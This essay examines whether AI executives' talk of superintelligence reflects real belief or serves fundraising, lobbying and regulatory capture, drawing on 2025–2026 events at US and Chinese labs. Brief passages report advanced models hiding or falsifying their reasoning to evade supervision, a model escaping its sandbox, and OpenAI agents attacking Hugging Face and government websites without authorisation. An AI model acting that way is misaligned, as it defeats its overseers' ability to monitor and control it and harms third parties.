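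Suleyman announced the superintelligence team in November 2025, with Karén Simonyan, Inflection's former chief scientist, as its chief scientist. Both had come to Microsoft through a deal with Inflection 20 months earlier, when Microsoft's contract with OpenAI still barred it from pursuing AGI alone. Microsoft at first had them work on consumer products such as its Copilot assistant. In March 2026 it gave Copilot to another executive so that Suleyman could concentrate on building models. The change is better evidence of a real effort than the team's name, because it moved a senior leader's time away from a product Microsoft sells. But a company unhappy with Copilot's progress would do the same.

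In late June 2026, Meta hired the founders of Virtue AI, including the Berkeley professor Dawn Song, to make its AI systems more reliable. It let the group go about three months later. *Meta parts ways with Virtue AI* (Gold, 2026) quotes a spokesperson saying the arrangement "didn't work out as planned". Meta blamed a clash of working styles and said its lab was still working on safety, according to *메타, AI 안전 전문가들 영입 3개월 만에 해고* (전, 2026).

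Seven weeks later, Wang warned that humanity could lose control of AI that improves itself. Someone who believed this would badly want safety specialists, so the episode is evidence that his company is not acting on the warning, but only weak evidence, because one team can fail to fit for ordinary reasons.

### What insiders fear

Staff at Anthropic and OpenAI have used models that the public has not. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Axios, 24 November), Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources and reported that many employees no longer believe their strongest internal models can be released safely. Some think researchers can fix the problem, and others want the companies to stop training new models. Several said they feared executives would choose profit over safety.

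Their main worry is that the models are learning to evade supervision. Researchers have relied on a model's written reasoning to catch it breaking rules, but the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a false version for the people checking it. OpenAI could cite its new safety requirements and Altman's public praise for his chief scientist's proposal to limit AI development across the industry. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us".

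These fears count against the theory that superintelligence talk is only a way to raise money. People who thought their employer was exaggerating would have no reason to be frightened of its products. Many of these employees also own shares, and a report that the best models can't be sold would not obviously raise the share price, though it might excite some investors. However, the sources spoke anonymously, so they risked little by talking. Two dozen people are also a small fraction of two companies with thousands of employees, and frightened employees are more likely than others to call a reporter.

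Resigning usually costs staff money, because they give up shares they have not yet earned. *AISN #81*, the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10% but judged current models to be low-risk. He stayed, so the same fear can lead one person to leave and another to stay and work on the problem.

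David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left by early October, calling the company's culture "broken" (Digital Market Reports, *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns*, 2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slowed down when it needed to. Robinson's job gave him an unusually good view of how the company handled its test results. But he was criticizing its conduct, and a company that only sold AI services could also have a broken safety culture. Coxon's complaint is better evidence that a lab is trying to build something far beyond today's AI, because it would make little sense if the lab weren't.

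### Selling shares

In October 2025, OpenAI employees sold about $6.6 billion of shares at a price that valued the company at $500 billion. People sometimes treat such sales as proof that insiders don't believe their company's claims, but OpenAI had authorised sales of more than $10 billion, and CNBC reported that people inside the company took the shortfall as a vote of confidence. A year later OpenAI was seeking a valuation of $1.25 trillion, so employees who kept their shares have done better.

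A sale is weak evidence of doubt. Suppose an engineer at Halden has $10 million, all in Halden shares, and believes there is an even chance that they will triple and an even chance that they will become worthless. On average she expects a gain of 50%, so she is very optimistic. The Kelly criterion, a standard rule for deciding how much to stake on a favourable bet, would still have her keep only a quarter of her wealth in the shares:

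0.5 − 0.5 ÷ 2 = 0.25

She should sell $7.5 million worth. An engineer with the same hopes and a large fortune elsewhere might sell nothing.

Belief in superintelligence isn't clearly a reason to hold shares. Superintelligence could make them enormously valuable, but a government could also seize control of the technology, and an engineer who fears a catastrophe might prefer to sell and spend the money now. Staff who expect only booming sales of coding tools would also keep their shares. It would be better evidence if someone who was already rich borrowed to buy more.

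### Believers choose these jobs

Surveys of lab staff would probably find many who expect superintelligence soon, partly because of who applies. In a hypothetical field of 1,000 qualified researchers, 200 expect it within ten years. Half of those 200 want to work at a leading lab, compared with a tenth of the other 800. If the labs hire everyone who wants to join, 100 of their 180 staff (56%) expect superintelligence within ten years, compared with 20% of the field. This gap would exist even if nobody learned anything inside the labs. Executives' speeches strengthen the effect because they also serve as job advertisements.

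Resignations can distort the evidence in the other direction. If 40 of those 180 employees are seriously afraid of what they are building and 30 of them quit, the frightened share falls from 22% to 7%. The lab will look calmer even though no one has become less afraid.

Whether employees who stay change their minds is more informative than how many of them believe in superintelligence. Mills reports that recent breakthroughs shocked researchers at both companies. Most of those researchers had probably joined expecting fast progress, so their surprise is harder to explain by the kind of people who apply to work there.

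## Are warnings about superintelligence aimed at regulators?

The frightened employees at OpenAI and Anthropic mostly spoke to reporters anonymously, and a few resigned. Chief executives voice similar fears in Senate hearings, at the White House and in essays that legislators read, so critics suspect them of lobbying.

The suspicion that labs aim these warnings at regulators rests on the idea of regulatory capture, in which a regulator ends up serving the industry it oversees. The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that established companies often want regulation because it keeps competitors out. A lab that warns about superintelligence may persuade officials that they need its advice, and may also bring about safety rules that it can afford and smaller rivals can't. If testing and paperwork cost $50 million a year, they would take less than 0.1%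 of Anthropic's revenue at its current rate, but half the revenue of a start-up earning $100 million. The warnings also advertise the lab's products, since customers may assume that a model powerful enough to threaten humanity can write good software.

The opposing reading is that the executives who warn are sincere and that most of the industry fights regulation. For years the richest technology companies played down the danger. According to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, Mark Zuckerberg met Elon Musk in 2014 hoping to persuade him to tone down his warnings, because lawmakers might conclude that companies like Facebook were endangering the world. If warnings were a good way to get favourable rules, the companies with the largest lobbying budgets should have been the first to use them.

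### What the companies asked for before 2026

In Senate testimony in May 2023, OpenAI CEO Sam Altman proposed an agency that would license AI models above a certain level of ability and withdraw licences from companies that broke its safety standards. Days later, he, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever published a plan for governing superintelligence. The Decoder reported that the plan warned against applying similar standards to technology "far below this bar". Such a threshold would have spared small companies until they built something that could compete with OpenAI's best models.

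In June 2023 TIME reported that OpenAI had also lobbied European officials to soften the EU's AI Act, arguing that general-purpose systems like its own should not automatically count as high-risk. OpenAI was asking for strict rules on future models while opposing such rules for the models it was selling.

When Altman returned to the Senate in May 2025, he told the Commerce Committee that requiring government approval before a model's release would be disastrous, although his own earlier licensing plan had come close to that. Many senators had been worried about AI in 2023, but Ted Cruz, who chaired the 2025 hearing, was worried that regulation would help China. Altman may have changed his mind, but because his message changed with his audience, outsiders can learn little from it about what he believes.

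Bills are a harder test because they would bind the companies soon. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, would have required companies that spent more than $100 million training a model to test it for catastrophic risks and keep the ability to shut it down. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic asked for changes that weakened the state's power to act before any harm occurred, then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Musk supported the bill, but Newsom vetoed it.

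In 2025 Anthropic endorsed a milder successor, SB 53, which Newsom signed. It requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Anthropic already published such a plan, so the law changed little for Anthropic but made its rivals publish one too. OpenAI asked California to accept compliance with federal or European arrangements instead. Anthropic also campaigned that year against a proposal in Congress to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. The Senate removed the proposal by 99 votes to 1.

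The capture theory predicts that a lab that warns loudly will also support proposed rules. This fits Anthropic fairly well, but OpenAI warned about superintelligence and then opposed or tried to weaken proposed laws.

Political spending is split in the same way. In August 2025 Brockman and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz helped launch Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million that opposes strict state AI laws. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which backs candidates who favour AI safeguards. It is unusual for a company to fund support for rules it would have to obey, but the gift was tiny for Anthropic, which under its original contract with SpaceX would soon be paying that much for compute every twelve hours.

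### The call for a slowdown

Dario Amodei's warnings began long before Anthropic's share sale. In a 38-page essay in January, he warned that superhuman AI could do civilisation-level damage, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). In June he proposed rules modelled on aviation safety. Outside testers would examine every model above a compute threshold for cyberattack and bioweapon abilities, loss of control and automated research, and the government could block unsafe releases (*Dario Amodei Proposes Sweeping AI Policy Framework Across Five Fronts*, 2026).

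In the September essay, Amodei went further and asked companies to slow down. He acknowledged that his warnings get Anthropic accused of hype and regulatory capture. He wrote that a pause had made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from studying them. He gave two reasons for changing his mind: AI was speeding up its own development, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

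A sceptic can instead explain that change by OpenAI's position in the race. A pause in 2023 would have left OpenAI in front, but by September 2026 Anthropic was winning. A sincere person could also have changed his mind, because in 2023 no swarm of AI agents had yet attacked another company.

Michael Burry, the investor known for betting against American mortgages before the 2008 crash, called the united front "self-serving". Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026) relays his four objections from the financial site The Street.

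Burry first argued that large language models are not AGI, so there is nothing meaningful to slow down. This claim about the technology has held up poorly. Two months later, Claude helped find the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that the Lean and Mathlib communities certified as correct, and agents can break into companies whether or not anyone calls them AGI.

His second objection was that fast competition benefits established companies. If so, slowing it would hurt them, which weakens the charge of self-interest. A slowdown could still protect them if it kept every company in its current position.

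Burry also said that warnings of danger work as hype before a share sale, and that the campaign might hide slowing growth. Growth did slow, with Anthropic's revenue rising by $6.9 billion between the first and second quarters of 2026 and by $5.4 billion between the second and third. But Anthropic published those figures before it sold its shares, so the warnings did not hide the slowdown from buyers. The hype charge is harder to dismiss. Anthropic's shares rose on the day in November when it announced that it was slowing down, as Burry would expect if warnings of danger attract investors.

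Burry is not a neutral judge. He later said he was hoping for a crash that would stop both companies' share sales, according to TechSpot's *"The Big Short" investor says he's rooting for a crash*. That doesn't make him wrong, but his remarks deserve the same skepticism as Amodei's.

Most of the reactions Slashdot collected match the speakers' interests. Musk, Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind welcomed the essay or the idea of slowing down, and Microsoft's Satya Nadella told staff that companies must take time to make AI safe. All four ran companies that would gain time to catch up with Anthropic. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia would sell fewer chips in a slowdown, advised the industry to "run as fast as you can". Amodei fits this pattern least well, because Anthropic, as the leader, has the most to lose if rivals catch up.

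Yann LeCun, Meta's former AI chief, mocked Amodei for saying in 2019 that OpenAI's GPT-2 was too dangerous to release. The example weakens Amodei's record as a forecaster, but it also suggests he is sincere, since he was giving the same kind of warning two years before Anthropic existed.

Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted that Amodei was very concerned but "not concerned enough to delay the Anthropic IPO". A delay would have been strong evidence that the concern was sincere, but going ahead is only weak evidence against it, because a sincere lab would also want the money. Karpf's more damaging criticism is of Amodei's comparison between evaluators inside AI companies and the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Bank supervisors have influence because the government can punish the bank, and Anthropic's voluntary arrangement includes no such threat.

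### What Anthropic asked Congress for

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Under Anthropic's bill, the government could block a model only by convincing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Evaluators would not need a licence, and the bill would override some state laws. Anthropic replied that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

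The draft proposed less regulation than Amodei's public essays did. A company might do this because it wants credit for demanding strict rules while hoping to live under loose ones, or because a Congress reluctant to regulate would pass nothing stronger. Either way, the draft doesn't fit the classic form of regulatory capture well. A company trying to shut out small competitors would have wanted expensive licences, and Lawfare notes that Amodei repeatedly asks legislators to spare smaller companies that are not at the frontier. The override of state laws fits the usual aims of large companies much better, and it is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's campaign the year before.

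Amodei's plan would also need government help because an agreement among competitors to release better products more slowly looks like illegal collusion. Amodei concedes that some forms of coordination are "legally challenging". A legal exemption could make the industry safer and also enrich its members.

On 29 September, two weeks after the September essay, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord did not slow any of the companies. It is voluntary, and Kanchwala, in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*, points out that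 it creates no binding rules.

If executives issued the warnings to avoid binding rules, they got what they wanted. But Trump had called the growing concern about AI a "hoax" two weeks earlier, so executives who wanted his favour could have won it more easily by playing down the risks.

### The race with China

Executives and politicians cite competition with China to argue for opposing policies. In 2025 OpenAI cited it when asking the White House for relief from state AI laws. Trump cites it against any slowdown. Amodei cites it to explain why he wants to slow development but not stop it, writing that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Because the argument can support almost any policy, a company's use of it is weak evidence about that company's strategy.

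Outsiders can at least work out the consequences of Amodei's version. He says that American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, and that an extra year or two of preparation would greatly reduce the risk. Suppose the lead is nine months, American labs halve their pace and Chinese labs keep theirs. China would catch up after 18 months, when the slowdown would have added only nine months of preparation. Adding a full year would take two years at half pace. So his plan needs either an agreement with China or export controls that slow Chinese labs too, and he asks for both.

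Export controls would also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors, but Anthropic has given up revenue for its position. In 2025 it stopped serving companies under Chinese ownership, which Amodei says cost it several hundred million dollars. The ban also helped Anthropic commercially by making Claude harder for Chinese rivals to copy.

### Wang's post and OpenAI's limits

Alexandr Wang's post of 22 November did not ask the government for anything. He announced that superintelligence was arriving, wrote that he could hardly imagine humanity keeping control over "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement", and criticised colleagues who treat superintelligence as inevitable. Lichtenberg reports that the post drew more than 8 million views in half a day. Jon Favreau, once Barack Obama's speechwriter, wanted elected officials to stop the labs, and the conservative broadcaster Megyn Kelly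 asked how many more warnings people needed.

Wang's post makes little sense as an advertisement, because it praised a rival's model. It also makes little sense as an attempt at regulatory capture, since Wang proposed no rule, and in August Zuckerberg had asked Washington not to impose a fixed review period on new models. Wang probably meant what he wrote. But he gave up nothing by writing it, and the hostile reaction seems to have surprised him, so he hadn't knowingly accepted it.

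Eight days later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman formally proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved, and a lab would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each threshold. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, found that the proposal left out where the first limit should be, who would check, and what would happen to a lab that ignored it.

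The post does suggest measuring progress by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. If a model gives three successive correct words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the geometric mean is 1/4 and the perplexity is its inverse, 4. A lower score means better prediction. Labs could compare scores only if they all used the same text and none had trained on it. The score also doesn't directly measure whether a model will break out of a test environment, the kind of failure that had worried OpenAI.

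OpenAI wrote that it would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future. In an essay the same day, Amodei promised that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible. Each company would decide for itself whether its condition had been met, so neither promise requires any sacrifice yet. *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) compared Altman's post to a headline from the satirical newspaper *The Onion*. The mockery is a little unfair, since a lab that slowed alone might hand the lead to a less careful one. But OpenAI could have named a limit it would accept if others accepted it too, which would have given outsiders a specific commitment to hold it to.

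### Pauses, delays and a lost contract

Some companies did give something up in 2026.

| Company and act | When | What it gave up |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic refuses the Pentagon's terms | February | A contract worth up to $200 million, and possibly much more |
| Meta delays its Muse model | 2026 | Months of use and sales |
| OpenAI pauses training of its most advanced models | August and September | Weeks of progress |
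| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | September | Sales of its newest model |
| Anthropic postpones its next training run | November | At least six weeks |

According to Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026), OpenAI's first pause came after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, a sealed test environment. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* also cited early evidence that its upcoming Astra model might reach the company's highest level of cyberattack risk. By 11 September, OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra anyway.

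Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that the release was so popular that OpenAI ran short of compute and stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. Altman was meanwhile discussing a joint pause with staff. The second pause in training came later that month, and the shortage could have made it much cheaper. Suppose Halden AI stops a training run for six weeks while customers are queueing for capacity. If the idle chips can earn $100 million a week, Halden takes in $600 million during the pause. Without the queue, it would lose the same six weeks of research and also pay for idle machines.

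OpenAI announced on 28 September, the day before the White House meeting, that it was shelving GPT-6.1 Astra. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, reports that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour. OpenAI had just disclosed that its agents had accessed government websites without permission, so releasing a more persistent model that week would have been reckless even for a company concerned only with legal risk. BFM.ru's *OpenAI заявила о паузе в гонке ИИ, но эксперты ей не поверили* reports that experts who spoke to the Russian radio station Business FM doubted that OpenAI would give its rivals time and suspected a publicity motive.

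The publicity theory cannot explain everything, since a company seeking good headlines would not want to admit that its agents broke into government sites. Mowshowitz's *AI #195* notes that a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. The shelving therefore delayed OpenAI's next release by about two months at most, which is a real loss in an industry where leads are short.

Wang has presented Meta's delay of Muse as a sign of restraint, but companies also postpone models that aren't good enough. In March 2026 The New York Times reported that Meta had delayed a model because it trailed rivals' models in internal tests. Unless Meta shows that Muse was ready to sell, the delay is weak evidence of caution.

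*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's statement that no safety or security incident caused Anthropic's six-week pause in pretraining. American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, he argued. If Anthropic's lead were three months, the pause would use up almost half of it. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) adds that Anthropic moved over 100 staff to safety work, which takes people away from making models more capable. Part of the delay, however, was for protecting the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. A company with no interest in public safety would guard them too, because a thief who copied them would have its main product.

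Early in 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In late February Trump told federal agencies to stop using Claude, and the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk. That label also threatened Anthropic's sales to defence contractors. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours. Anthropic sued and won an early ruling from a federal judge in California.

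The contract was worth little to Anthropic, but its finance chief told the court that the government's measures could cut 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. Revenue then grew enormously, but Amodei couldn't have known it would, so the refusal was still a financial risk. Anthropic benefited too, as many researchers admired the stand and Claude rose to the top of Apple's free app chart. The company may also have feared blame if an unreliable model chose the wrong target.

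Timnit Gebru, who once co-led Google's AI ethics team, accuses AI companies of stoking fears of extinction to avoid discussing real harms, such as autonomous weapons. Her accusation fits Anthropic badly, because Anthropic fought the government over autonomous weapons. A company hoping to capture its regulator would also have been unlikely to start that dispute. But the dispute was about how a customer could use existing models, so a company that expected AI to stay much as it is could have taken the same position. The dispute is good evidence that Anthropic will make sacrifices for some of its principles, but it is almost no help in judging whether the company has a superintelligence strategy.

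### Does sincerity matter?

Some scholars of science and society think the argument about motives is incomplete. Barkett (2026) argues in *The Compulsory Imaginary* that talk about AGI gives companies authority over the future whether or not they mean it. The paper compares two essays from autumn 2024, Altman's *The Intelligence Age* and Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, and finds four rhetorical moves in both. Each writer denies being a prophet but prophesies anyway, presents AGI as the next step in history, admits some risks within a mainly hopeful story, and makes companies like his own seem necessary without mentioning that they sell products.

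Amodei still makes some of these moves. Mowshowitz, who worries far more about AI than Barkett does, complains that Amodei feels obliged to open each essay with AI's great potential. Amodei also writes in his November essay that Anthropic's founders believed the company could reduce the overall risk from AI, which openly presents the company as necessary.

Barkett accepts that such essays may be meant to raise valuations and calm regulators, but thinks this explanation is incomplete. Investors and officials come to treat the chief executive as a steward of humanity's future, and that role gives him interests he didn't have before. If so, making companies disclose their motives would not solve the problem.

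In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) distinguishes ordinary hype, which ends in disappointment when a product fails to arrive, from "deep hype", which places its promises so far ahead that nobody can check them. This keeps attention and investment coming. Uncertainty about what AGI is, when it will arrive and what it will be worth helps to sustain the promise, and its supporters present regulation as obsolete.

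The 2025 paper describes Musk's postponed dates and OpenAI's missing threshold well, but it is less accurate about other claims. OpenAI set a deadline for its research intern and met it, and forecasters who dismissed the companies' dates did worse than those who believed them. In autumn 2026 Amodei was asking for a law, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that AGI's promoters present regulation as obsolete.

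Both papers risk explaining too much, because if optimism and warnings both build authority, no statement by a chief executive could count against the theory. Barkett also examined only two essays, with no evidence about how readers responded, and concedes that imitation or market pressure might explain some of the similarity.

It could help to look for the same four moves in essays by Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer who runs no AI company and urges safety-minded staff to leave the frontier labs. If his essays contained most of them, the moves would come from the subject and not from the company's position.

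Researchers could also measure whether people trust the labs more after a warning. The evidence from the autumn is mixed. The White House accord left the companies to police themselves, as Barkett would expect, but Wang's post made Favreau and Kelly want someone else to take charge. If the labs' own warnings led to a law that took decisions about releasing models away from them, that would be strong evidence against both papers.

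## What do Chinese executives claim, and to whom?

In September 2025 Alibaba's Eddie Wu became the first head of a large, established Chinese technology company to make superintelligence the subject of a major speech. He gave it at Apsara, the annual conference of Alibaba's cloud business in Hangzhou. A giant screen showed the words "Roadmap to Artificial Superintelligence", according to NBC News' *China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence*.

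### Wu's three stages

Geopolitechs' *Alibaba CEO* has a full English transcript of Wu's remarks. Wu said that AGI "now appears inevitable" and would free people from 80% of routine work. Superintelligence, which Chinese firms often abbreviate as ASI, would follow in three stages. In the first, AI learns from the text people have written. In the second, where Wu placed the industry in 2025, it uses software tools to carry out tasks that people set. In the third, it improves itself until it surpasses humans.

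Wu thought AI would need raw data from the physical world, instead of people's summaries of it, to reach the third stage. A carmaker planning a new model relies on customer surveys, for example, but an AI with all the data from the cars might design a better car than any human team. AI would also have to build its own training systems and keep learning from experience. He gave no date for this.

He was more specific about Alibaba's part. He predicted that large AI models would replace today's operating systems and run on perhaps five or six enormous cloud platforms worldwide. Alibaba wants its Qwen models, most of which are free to download, to become the "Android" of AI, and its cloud to supply the computing power. Wu called tokens, the fragments of text that models process and cloud companies charge for, "the electricity of the future". He also mentioned Alibaba's three-year plan to spend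 380 billion yuan on AI infrastructure.

Every stage of this roadmap would bring Alibaba more cloud customers, and the second would do so even if the third never came. Irene Zhang, an editor at the China newsletter ChinaTalk, told NBC News that the vision was "directly based on Alibaba's business model". Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, said that "in reality, they're selling cloud services". Zhang and Sheehan are probably right about what would pay for Alibaba's data centres, but that doesn't show Wu was insincere, since someone who sells cloud computing could easily come to believe in a future that needs a lot of it.

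Observers found the speech surprising because large Chinese companies had avoided grand claims since 2020. That October, Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, publicly criticised financial regulators. Days later the authorities halted the share sale of Ant Group, the payments company he controlled, and in 2021 they fined Alibaba about $2.8 billion. Afra Wang, who researches Chinese technology, told NBC News that talk of ASI was "definitely something new" among the biggest companies.

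The break was less sudden than it looked. ChinaTalk quoted Wu in early 2025 calling AGI Alibaba's "ultimate goal" and arguing that, because wages make up half of world output, achieving it would create the world's largest industry. By then President Xi Jinping had met the heads of leading technology companies, which many took as a sign that the crackdown was over.

### What Alibaba has said since

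Wu returned to the subject at Apsara on 22 September 2026. Yicai Global's *Alibaba CEO Says Machines Could Outthink Humans 1,000-Fold* (2026) reports his estimate that machines do less than 3% as much thinking as people and could eventually do 1,000 times as much as people do, a more than 30,000-fold increase. The figure of 1,000 seems to come from an analogy with physical work, 99.9% of which Wu said machines already do. Machines would do the same share of the world's thinking if they did 1,000 times as much as people.

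The estimate is about the amount of thinking, not its quality. Billions of copies of an ordinary model could do that much thinking without any of them being superintelligent, so the estimate fits a company that sells tokens at least as well as one trying to build ASI.

Alibaba still describes artificial superintelligence (ASI) as a goal. 李 (2026), in *为了1000倍于人类的机器思考，阿里准备做这三件事*, reports that it plans versions of Qwen with 5 to 10 trillion parameters to move "toward ASI". Wu described recursive self-improvement as the way to get there. As evidence, Alibaba said that its Qwen3.8-Max model had spent more than a month improving itself without human help, completing 33 rounds, and that its score on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis rose from 40 to 45. But Alibaba credited the gain to self-improvement together with other training methods, so the increase doesn't show how much the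 model achieved on its own.

Joe Tsai, Alibaba's chairman, talks about AI differently from Wu. Two weeks after Wu's 2025 speech, Tsai told the American podcast *All-In* that AI was not a race between countries and that the speed of adoption mattered most (Benzinga, *Alibaba's Joe Tsai Pushes Back On US-China 'AI Race' Rhetoric*, 2025). At a technology fair in Paris in June 2026, he said that Alibaba was investing across the whole AI industry instead of betting on one part of it (Ye, *‘We’re all in’*, 2026). In a press release for the event where Wu spoke of machine thinking, Tsai talked about guiding AI "toward value creation" (Media OutReach Newswire, *Alibaba Unveils Roadmap on Full-Stack AI Strategy*, 2026).

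The two men could have different interests, but their audiences also differ. Tsai often spoke to foreigners, and the American government decides which advanced chips Chinese companies may buy. A Chinese chairman who boasted on an American podcast of racing to superintelligence would strengthen the case for tighter export controls.

### The other leaders

| Speaker | When | Setting | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|
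| Pony Ma, Tencent | May 2023 | Annual shareholders' meeting | AI is a chance that comes once in centuries, but a month's lead matters little |
| Yang Zhilin, Moonshot | By early 2025 | Quoted by ChinaTalk | AGI is the only meaningful thing to do in the next ten years |
| Robin Li, Baidu | By early 2025 | Quoted by ChinaTalk | The most powerful AI is far from AGI |
| Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek | May 2026 | Private meeting with potential investors | DeepSeek works only on AGI |
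| Yan Junjie, MiniMax | 10 July 2026 | Letter to staff | He will take no salary until AGI |
| Tang Jie, Zhipu | 11 July 2026 | Letter to staff and partners | Zhipu will aim at AGI, not quick revenue |
| Zhang Peng, Zhipu | 9 November 2026 | Industry forum in Changsha | AI that trains itself is one of four tasks on the road to AGI |

Liang's remarks are the most revealing because he didn't intend to publish them. Feng (2026), in *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s surprising philosophy revealed in leak*, reports that a transcript of the nearly four-hour meeting spread on Chinese social media in July. DeepSeek did not confirm that it was genuine. But Stanciuc (2026), in *DeepSeek pauses fundraising after founder's leaked comments go viral*, reports that Liang then told prospective backers to hold off on a second round of funding and was frustrated that others had shared his private comments.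 His frustration suggests the transcript is genuine, since he would have had less reason to complain in those terms about a forgery.

Liang told the investors that everything except AGI was a by-product. 林 (2026), in *梁文锋与投资人4小时闭门会内容流出 AGI才是目标 不急着现在抢芝麻*, quotes him comparing today's app users and business revenue to sesame seeds, with the watermelon still to come. DeepSeek prices its models to recover the cost of a batch of servers in about ten months and doesn't try to earn more. According to 刘 (2026), in *梁文锋4小时投资会讲话流出*, Liang thinks models must next learn continually, then help design their successors, and finally work in the physical world as robots.

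Liang was asking investors for money, so the AGI claim could have been a way to attract funding and excuse a lack of revenue. But his frankness about revenue also put off at least one investor, who took part in the negotiations and told 刘 that their firm stayed out partly because DeepSeek wouldn't explain how it would make money or how investors could later sell. Liang also put in about 20 billion yuan himself, the largest share of a round of about 51 billion.

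Liang's statement that DeepSeek did not exist for the sake of a stock market listing is harder to accept, because 林 reports that the company was preparing to list in Shanghai in 2027. A listing would help him keep a stable team, the one interest he said he could never give up, because staff could sell the shares they had earned.

The two July letters also came at convenient moments. 可 (2026), in *巨浪已来”，智谱创始人唐杰内部信曝光，重磅计划公布*, points out that early investors in MiniMax and Zhipu had just become free to sell their shares. MiniMax's share price fell 18% on 9 July and almost 10% the next day, when Yan published his letter. He also promised staff 4% of the company from his own holding over four years, and another 1% to support open-source developers. At that week's price, the 5% was worth about HK$4.2 billion. Unlike the salary, this was a real sacrifice, but any company with a collapsing share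 price needs to persuade its researchers to stay.

Tang announced that Zhipu would spend two years pursuing AGI instead of short-term sales. Three days earlier, Zhipu had begun selling about $4 billion of new shares, according to The Standard (2026). In the text published in 36氪's *智谱创始人唐杰发布内部信* (2026), Tang defined AGI as the sum of all human intelligence, able to produce original knowledge on the level of the theory of relativity. That is closer to what Wu calls ASI than to Wu's AGI, which only has to relieve people of most routine work. The two men are therefore promising very different machines when they say "AGI".

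The leaders of Tencent and ByteDance, which owns TikTok, say less about AGI. In 2023, Tencent's Ma compared AI to the industrial revolution and remarked that producing the light bulb a month earlier hardly mattered in the long run. Zuckerberg, by contrast, puts a high value on a two-month lead. ByteDance set up a long-term AGI research programme in January 2025, so its leaders' relative quiet does not mean the company lacks interest.

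### What each audience wants to hear

Chinese executives, like American ones, talk to a government they hope to influence, but they also need its permission to release chatbots to the public. Baidu showed its Ernie chatbot in March 2023 but had to wait months for a licence to release it, according to ChinaTalk. The state's "AI Plus" policy promotes the use of AI in manufacturing, education, health care and other fields. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang has said that China "will not blindly follow trends or engage in unrestrained international competition".

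This encourages executives to talk about useful products and national goals. The title of Zhang's talk in Changsha referred to large models running on home-grown computing power, and he stressed that Zhipu now trains and runs its models on Chinese chips, according to the Hunan news site Rednet. Tang wrote that AI must serve national strategy. Liang's leaked admission that China depended on Nvidia's chips was awkward in this climate, though he also predicted that Chinese chips would prove themselves within a year.

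The usual Chinese term for AGI, 通用人工智能, can also mean "general-purpose AI", which helps companies please officials and investors at once. The Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, endorsed its development in 2023, and the party newspaper *People's Daily* later explained that the term meant AI able to do many kinds of task. An executive who uses it can promise investors a machine as capable as people while promising officials a versatile tool. "Superintelligence" doesn't have this double meaning, which may be another reason why Wu's speech stood out.

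Investors in Hong Kong and New York, where Alibaba's shares trade, give executives the opposite incentive. Alibaba's shares soared after Wu's 2025 speech, and Zhipu's market value exceeded HK$1 trillion in June 2026. Researchers probably give executives the same incentive as investors do. Liang said that an organisation that truly believes in AGI has an advantage in attracting and organising talent.

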